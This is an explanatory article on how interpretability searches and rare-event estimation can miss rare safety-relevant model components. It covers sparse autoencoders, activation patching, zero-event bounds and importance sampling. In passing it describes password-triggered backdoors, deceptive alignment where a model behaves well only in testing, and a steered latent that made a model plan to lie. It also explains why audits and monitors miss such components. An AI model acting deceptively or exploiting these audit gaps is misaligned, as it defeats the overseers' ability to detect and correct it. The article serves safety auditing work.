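# Coverage guarantees in interpretability searches and the risk of missing rare safety-relevant components

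## What does it mean to search inside a model, and what counts as a miss?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the mechanisms it produces and mostly do not understand them. Researchers therefore have to search for the parts that produce a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, or that represent a concept, such as deception. A large model has billions of candidate parts, so every practical search takes shortcuts that can miss relevant ones. A coverage guarantee is a proved or statistical bound on how much a search has missed, or on how large the missed part can be, under stated assumptions. It matters most when a search finds nothing and someone wants to conclude that the model contains nothing dangerous.

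*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), describes two ways to search a model. Researchers can break the network into parts and work out what each part does, or they can start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. A component is anything such a search can return, whether a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature, or a group of these.

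### Activations, features and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn revises that vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and each neuron computes a single number from the vector at its own position.

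Much of the field searches for features instead of the seemingly natural units, neurons and attention heads, because single neurons and heads seem to respond to several kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that stands for one concept or function, such as "this text is in French".

One explanation for the mixed responses is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three features in a two-dimensional plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its direction and −½ along each of the others. Replacing negative readings with zero recovers all three values exactly. This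 depends on features being mostly inactive. When all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, the same vector as when no feature is active, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

### Dictionaries and patching

Researchers often separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simpler network that reconstructs the model's activations from a large learned dictionary of directions. It writes each activation x as approximately b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary's directions and the f's are strengths of zero or more. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength, so that only a few entries are active at once. An entry is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not match a feature of the model. A latent is alive if it ever activates.

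In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, which is one place a missed feature could be.

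An SAE provides candidates, and researchers then intervene on the model to find out which components a behaviour depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations with values saved from a run on a different input and observing how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts about landmarks, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". If replacing one activation in the Colosseum run with its value from the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two cases.

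A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, so researchers average over many pairs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, defines a component's contribution as c(n) = |I(n)|, where I(n) is the mean change in a chosen measure of the output when researchers patch component n. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for each component and each pair. If every neuron at every token position counts separately, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the contributions of all components at once, with about as much computation as three passes through the model. In practice, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), researchers screen components with such approximations and intervene directly only on a short list.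 The result is often a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour.

### Precision, recall and the missing denominator

A search can be judged by its precision, the share of returned items that are relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant items that it returns. Suppose that 100 neurons matter for some behaviour and a search returns 80 neurons, 60 of which are among the 100. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, with 20 false positives and 40 misses, or false negatives.

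False positives are much easier to find than misses. Patching each of the 80 returned neurons reveals the 20 false positives. The 40 misses are among the billions of neurons that the search did not return, and without further assumptions, the only sure way to find them is to patch all of those too, which is the computation the shortcut was meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues likewise write that false positives in attribution patching are "typically not a big issue", because verification reveals them, while false negatives have no such easy remedy.

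The same imbalance holds for a single latent. To check that the bridge is present when the bridge latent activates, Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 of its activations and had another model grade the surrounding text. Checking the converse, that the latent activates whenever the bridge comes up, was harder because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, they tried the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article in several languages, which provides less evidence about the many other ways a text can refer to the bridge.

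Recall is also hard to calculate for a real model because nobody knows the denominator, the total number of components that matter. We could calculate the 60% above only because the example specified that 100 neurons matter. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and they do not know how to tell whether a dictionary has captured them all. They think theirs quite likely fell short by orders of magnitude.

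More computing power would help, but "all relevant components" has no definite meaning until researchers specify the behaviour, the inputs, the kind of component and the size of effect that counts. Kramár and colleagues could score their shortcuts against complete lists because they had made these choices. They studied neurons or parts of attention heads, used a single pair of prompts or a narrow family of them, chose one measure of the output, and measured the true effect of each component in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their lists are complete only for those choices, and would change with different prompts or with latents in place of neurons. Coverage can otherwise be measured against circuits that earlier researchers have documented, or behaviours that testers have deliberately planted in a model.

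### Four ways to miss a component

A search may miss a component because it is rarely active. A neuron that responds only to the name of one obscure chemical will stay inactive throughout a million sentences about other subjects, so a search that samples only those sentences will find no activation. Training a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), may also miss rare features. A toy model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an SAE can slightly lower its training loss by assigning extra latents to a common structure it already covers, possibly at the expense of rarer features.

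Other components are active often enough, but their average effect is small. If patching a head changes the output by 1 on one prompt in a hundred and by nothing on the rest, its mean effect is 0.01. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel, because c(n) takes the absolute value only after averaging. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that responded to one particular name in their prompts, and they note that the averaged score gives such components little importance. That is reasonable for a summary of how the model usually does the task, but it could hide a component that a safety auditor is looking for.

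Circuit searches have the same weakness because the standard procedure averages scores over a dataset and keeps the top-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when examples of one task rely on different mechanisms. Their prompts listed objects in boxes and then asked what one of the boxes contained. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit they found for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means matching the full model's behaviour, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who tested only questions about the first object would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit was incomplete.

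Redundancy causes a different kind of miss. When one component is removed, another takes over, so neither appears to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in GPT-2 small, an old and heavily studied model, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary". Removing them reduces the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. When the backups are removed as well, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone as an irrelevant component. No score built from those quantities in the intact model can then distinguish the two, however much data is used. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language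 Models* (2024) finds self-repair across ordinary training text and in several models, but the process is imperfect and noisy, which may leave some trace for a search to detect.

Finally, the search may use a unit that cannot represent a structure in the model. The days of the week lie on a loop in a model's activations, and a method that returns one straight direction at a time can return only pieces of that loop. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements in a Llama model for days, ages, temperatures and colours. The curves affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the output probabilities shifted smoothly. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well does, in a sense, preserve the loop, but it spreads it over many latents, so someone who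 inspects them one by one will rarely see it.

### Three kinds of assurance

The most direct assurance comes from measuring recall on known cases. For the GPT-2 heads above, Gong and colleagues scored each candidate by how much more its removal matters after the three main heads are removed. With this score, a documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. These percentages measure ranking, and calculating recall also requires a cutoff for how far down the list to read. The result is good evidence about that circuit, but applying the number to an unknown circuit assumes that the two are similar. The method also requires an analyst who can already name the main heads.

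A statistical bound doesn't require a list of right answers. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components they estimate to have the largest effects, patch random subsets of the rest, and calculate an upper bound on the effect of any component they missed. The result has the form "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ". It relies on assumptions about the sampling and how effects combine, and it covers only effects as the researchers chose to measure them. A dormant backup has no effect under that measure, so the search can miss it even when the bound is correct.

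The strictest guarantee is a proof over all inputs in a stated set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification software to certify circuits in standard vision models. They prove that for every input within a distance ε of some given images, including untested ones, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region. It also shows only that the circuit is sufficient, so other relevant components may be missing from it. In a toy network from the same paper, one component alone reproduces the output exactly on every input, and so does a separate pair of components. A search could return the single component with a valid proof and miss the pair.

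### Why a rarely active component can matter for safety

A part of a model that does almost nothing on almost every input can matter for safety, even though most engineering work could sensibly ignore it, because a single output can be very harmful and companies run models at enormous scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test, then reveals dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives a similar example in which a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is a little under 10%. In a billion real conversations, it would be expected about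 100 times.

Such a failure may depend on components that are inactive the rest of the time. However, an alarming latent is not necessarily a hazard. Templeton and colleagues found latents for backdoors in code, biological weapons and secrecy, and when they set the secrecy latent to five times its maximum, the model planned to lie to the user. They also caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and they are more interested in when such latents activate than in whether they exist. If a component activates once in 10 million conversations, a researcher's sample will probably not contain the inputs that would show when it activates.

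## What can a sample of inputs say about behaviour it never showed?

A sample that contains no case of a behaviour still limits how common the behaviour can be. Suppose it appears with probability p in each conversation, and n independent conversations contain no case of it. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

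Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A behaviour more frequent than 3/n would appear at least once in over 95% of samples of n inputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 10,000 clean prompts, the true rate p could still be as high as 0.0003. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce 300,000 events a day. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion clean prompts. The true rate may be zero, but no finite clean sample can distinguish zero from a sufficiently small rate.

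The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the behaviour whenever it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about the side effects of medical treatments, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a monitor catches only a fraction s of the cases, the bound becomes 3/(sn). With a monitor that catches one case in ten, the bound after 10,000 prompts rises from 0.0003 to 0.003.

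### The probability of meeting something new

The zero-event bound applies to one behaviour that the tester has specified in advance. A tester may also want to know how much of a model's behaviour the sample missed. A sample's missing mass is the total probability of all the items it does not contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it as the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the sample size n.

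Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 conversations through a model and notes which SAE latent is most active in each. The list contains 1,200 different latents, 150 of which appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 150/10,000, so the next conversation has about a 1.5% chance of adding a new latent to the list.

The estimate works because each conversation can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other 9,999. Exactly 150 conversations have a latent that appears in none of the others, so 1.5% were new relative to the rest. A latent with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of the estimate, and these are almost equal when p is small.

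The 1.5% does not determine how many latents remain unseen. It could consist of 300 latents that each lead one conversation in 20,000, or of 150,000 latents that each lead one in 10 million. Both cases would produce about 150 latents seen once. The estimate also does not depend on what the unseen latents do. A latent that leads one conversation in a billion adds a billionth to the missing mass, however dangerous it is, and this is far smaller than the estimate's sampling error of more than a tenth of a percentage point. The missing mass could therefore fall almost to zero while the one dangerous latent remained unseen. A concept too rare to have its own latent in the dictionary is not counted at all.

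### When the trigger is not in the test distribution

Both calculations assume that testers draw inputs independently and in the same proportions as in deployment. Ten thousand prompts written from a hundred templates are not independent draws. A mismatch in proportions is worse, because a larger sample does not correct it.

Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain 20-letter password. Ordinary test prompts never contain the password, so no sample of them will show the behaviour, however large. The bound of 3/n is correct for the test prompts, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker who knows the password can trigger the behaviour.

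A model could also behave differently in testing than in deployment. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only there. They suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible deployment input at least some small probability. This can work in principle, because if every input is at least w times as likely in the test as in deployment, the failure rate in deployment is at most 1/w times the rate in the test, and the zero-event bound becomes 3/(wn).

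However, the resulting guarantee can be very weak. With w = 0.001, the deployment rate could still be as high as 30% after 10,000 clean prompts. A test that samples random 20-letter strings could produce the password, but each string has only about a one in 2 × 10²⁸ chance of matching it. The proposal therefore needs methods that can estimate probabilities far below 1/n.

### Importance sampling

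Inputs vary in deployment, and the same input can produce different outputs because most models choose each token partly at random. Some methods estimate a probability over inputs and others estimate a probability over outputs to one fixed input, so their results are not interchangeable.

Importance sampling works for either. Researchers draw from a substitute distribution q in which the event is common. To correct for the substitution, they give each draw x that shows the event the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution. Draws without the event count as zero, and the average over all draws estimates the event's original probability.

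Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version gives the same answers once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered version has a weight of 1/1,000, the ratio of the two rates. Among 500 samples from the altered version, about 50 are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500 = 0.0001. Five hundred samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

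Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random string of tokens, for instance tokens common in Python code, would make a transformer output one particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers, which always output their most likely next token, so only the input varied. They obtained the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using roughly 65,000 runs. In the four-layer model, the best method's root-mean-square error corresponds to a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for always guessing the best constant.

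Wu and Hilton obtained even that result under favourable conditions. Their best method used importance sampling, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such methods often find no triggering input for the rarest tokens and return zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. They also used artificial inputs, drawing each token independently of the others. The approach now looks practical for less extreme rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on between one input in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

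In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained, open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

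To avoid so much sampling, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that steers it away from refusing. They tuned the steering strength and mixed the unsafe version with the original to keep the weights stable. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001, and across their tests they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

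They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, a method that is unreliable for probabilities near 0.0001 and almost useless for smaller ones. They left questions out of the comparison if those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiment doesn't verify numbers that small. Liu and colleagues later ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. The average estimate was off by 31% for disinformation, where about 2.6% of answers were harmful, and by 129% for illegal goods, where 0.25% were. Errors of that size would be tolerable for many safety decisions, but an error that leaves no sign in the data is a larger worry.

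### Harmful outputs that the altered model rarely produces

Suppose half the harmful answers in the example above are plain instructions and the other half hide the instructions in a story. Each kind has an original probability of 0.00005. The altered model writes plain instructions once in ten attempts, but the story version only once in a million. Almost every run of 500 samples will then contain only plain instructions, and the estimate will be about 0.00005, half the true value.

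About one run in 2,000 will include a story. That story's weight is 0.00005 ÷ 0.000001 = 50, which raises the run's estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. Importance sampling is unbiased in the sense that its estimates average to the true value over all possible runs. But a researcher who does only one run will nearly always get a number that is stable but wrong.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by retraining a model's weights to make the event more likely. The central difficulty is unobserved outputs, because well-behaved importance weights on the observed outputs don't guarantee that the retrained model covers the unobserved ones. The method penalises the model for concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. It was tested on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2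 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, always with a fixed input and with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events in GPT-2 rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples after training gave estimates that were, on average across events, within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of runs.

That is a large improvement over ordinary sampling, but the researchers had to supply a training signal that favours the event. Yang and colleagues argue that this signal needs high recall but not high precision. The method wastes samples if the signal also rewards some harmless outputs, but if it does not reward one way of producing the event, training may make the model less likely to produce the event that way, and the penalty on concentration cannot reverse this. As in a search for components, misses are harder to detect than false positives.

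A related problem arises when the definition of harm changes after the samples have been collected. Liu and colleagues used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and counted a story as an event if its toxicity score passed a threshold. Angell and colleagues' method, which samples from an altered model, had an error of 3% at the original threshold. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the error rose to 58%, because the altered model had been tuned to produce only the most toxic stories. Liu and colleagues' alternative always samples from the original model, but at intervals it copies partial responses that seem likely to lead to the event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to match. Its errors in the same test stayed below 15%.

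An estimate for one input is also a poor guide to other inputs, even rewordings of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times, with no attempt at a jailbreak. The estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one of its rewordings.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

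To forecast behaviour in deployment, researchers also need a distribution over inputs. Jones and colleagues give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities differ between queries even if every answer in a test is harmless, and the highest ones show how close the test came to a failure.

Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They assume that as the number of queries n grows, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries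 should have a probability of about 1 in 60. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions, with queries asking for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but a minority of large misses raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled full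 answers and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

These are forecasts rather than bounds. They depend on the tail keeping its shape beyond the sample, and on the ten highest values, which would differ in another test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. If a password appears in no test query, the ten highest values cannot reflect its effect.

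In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work towards rare inputs in stages, without access to the model's internals. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a response of at least 20,000 tokens, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those responses, keeping only variations that still produced at least 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719. Repeating the step raised the cutoff to 8,118, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 queries. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

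In four cases, Eshra and colleagues also used ordinary sampling, and their average results agreed with it, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. They tested ten open-weight models as well, using strings of 40 tokens picked at random with the help of a second language model. The estimates can depend heavily on this choice of inputs. For one Nvidia model, changing the second model lowered the estimate from 55% to 0.9%. They therefore describe their numbers as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in deployment.

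The staged method also works only if the behaviour varies by degree. A response of 1,719 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 878, so each stage can build on the last. Stages can't build on each other this way for a backdoor with a password if 19 correct letters produce the same ordinary answer as none.

### From a failure rate to a component

Even an accurate failure rate does not identify which parts of the model are responsible, because two networks can produce the same outputs, and so have the same failure rate, using entirely different components. Steering does not reveal the mechanism either, because a vector that makes harmful answers common is useful for importance sampling as long as the altered model produces the relevant harmful answers often enough, even if the unaltered model produces them in a different way.

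We can even know how often a model produces an output without having a single example of it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. If we treat the code as random, we can immediately calculate the probability of any particular output, even though finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. Wu and Hilton also tested methods that extrapolate from the distribution of a model's activations instead of searching for inputs, but these did worse than importance sampling.

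Methods that do find examples are more useful for finding components, because activation patching needs an input on which the behaviour occurs. But the examples can miss some forms of the behaviour. If the altered model in the earlier example produces only plain instructions, patching those answers will not reveal a component that it uses only for stories.

The zero-event bound also applies to components, with activations counted instead of behaviours. If one latent, chosen in advance, stays inactive on n independent inputs, then with 95% confidence it activates on at most about 3/n of such inputs. A claim about every inactive latent in a dictionary needs a looser bound, because any of them could have been missed by chance. For N latents, setting N(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the activation rate of p ≈ ln(20N)/n. For the 34 million latents of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary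 and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.002, compared with 0.0003 for a single latent. The bound grows only logarithmically with N, but it does not limit how large an effect an inactive latent could have when it does activate.

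## Which concepts do sparse autoencoders leave out?

The last section's bound on inactive latents covers only concepts that have a latent. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to assign them to whatever appears most often in its training text.

### Why frequent features come first

Training minimises the average, over many activations x, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

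Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and the f's and d's are the latents' strengths and directions. The sparsity penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

Because the loss is an average, a feature affects it in proportion to how often the feature occurs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* analyzes the simplest case, in which features lie at right angles to each other and feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of activations, always with strength 1. If the SAE has no latent for the feature, the feature adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. If it has one, it reconstructs the feature exactly, and only the sparsity penalty λ remains. The latent therefore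 lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so an SAE with N latents minimizes its loss by giving one to each of the N most frequent features.

If the sparsity coefficient λ is 0.1, a latent for a feature present in one activation in 1,000 lowers the average loss by 0.0009. A latent for a feature present in one in 10 million lowers it by 10,000 times less. The loss does not depend on what the model does with the feature, so training will favor a latent for a common turn of phrase over one for a rare sign of sabotage.

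Rare features are also slower to learn, even when the autoencoder has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average gradient training an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature occurs. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this frequency factor.

### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues looked for this effect in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century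 physicists, especially Feynman, barely counted, while one that mentioned such physicists with Feynman only as an example did not.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents. The model evidently had information about places that had no latent of their own. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those it mentioned rarely or never did not.

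To measure the relationship, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single, fairly unambiguous word can express, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for the word in text similar to the SAE's training data. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts in every category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. They counted a latent as alive if it activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

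| Latents in dictionary | Share dead | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

For the largest dictionary, this puts the threshold at about 8 occurrences per 100 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than that, and Templeton and colleagues expect a dictionary would need around a billion alive latents to include it.

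The threshold is gradual, so some concepts above it lack a latent and some below it have one. Templeton and colleagues speculate that its position reflects Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item is about 1/n as frequent as the first. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary covers the N most frequent, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

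Lowering the threshold takes much more compute. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a dictionary 80 times larger would take about 6,400 times as much compute to train.

The count of dead latents may also include rare latents, which are the ones that matter here. If tokens were independent, a latent that activates on one token in 12 million would have a 43% chance of never activating in the 10-million-token sample.

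The 60% figure for the boroughs could be somewhat too low, because the procedure misses a latent that ranks sixth or has a poor explanation. More importantly, a concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs may be represented in a similar way. This makes little difference to the accuracy of the reconstruction, but an auditor who reads latents one at a time may miss the concept, because each latent will often activate on ordinary text and only the combination identifies the concept.

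The test also relied on a list of boroughs. Nobody has a similar list of the dangerous concepts in a model, so an auditor can apply the relationship with frequency to those concepts more safely than the 60% figure.

SAEs can also miss rare visual concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE that had no dedicated latent for purple underparts in a collection of bird photographs, because very few of the birds had them. The paper also shows that picking the best match from a whole dictionary can inflate measured coverage, since the matching scores of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem because it considers five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size.

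### What larger dictionaries add

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra latents for new concepts and others to split concepts that a smaller dictionary already covers. The smallest of the three Claude dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each more specific. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

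Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called SAE stitching to separate these two kinds of growth. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented much the same information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2 small, they treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

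One study trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it was inactive. The second smallest SAE's error rose by half as much. A missing concept can therefore raise the reconstruction error, but the error alone does not identify the concept.

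The error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Stitching can show that a smaller dictionary is missing concepts, but it can't rule out gaps in the larger one, because both may lack the same concept. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to the largest one for Claude.

Some of the additional latents represent combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but a blue square then needs two active latents, each with strength 1. If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a single "blue square" latent can produce the same vector with a strength of √2. This lowers the sparsity penalty by about 30%, so training a large enough SAE will favour nine latents, one for each combination, even though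 they add no new information.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their dictionaries and found latents that combine several concepts. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. A dictionary with 49,152 latents may therefore cover far fewer distinct concepts.

The same saving can leave gaps in a latent that seems to cover a general concept. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary, no latent activates only while another is active. Every spaniel is a dog, so a "spaniel" latent that activates only alongside a "dog" latent would break this rule. The SAE can do better by making one latent represent both the dog and the breed, and leaving the "dog" latent inactive on spaniels. This is called feature absorption.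 In a safety audit, a latent that seems to represent lying could stay inactive during one kind of lie because another latent has absorbed it. An auditor who monitors only the first latent would miss that kind of lie, even though the dictionary covers it.

Even SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared such SAEs and found that many latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, but the latents without one were often interpretable too. A single training run therefore probably misses interpretable features that another run would find. Some of these differences may be harmless, however. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when a concept lies along a curve, there are many equally valid ways to divide the curve among latents, and different runs may produce different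 divisions.

### Curves that use up latents

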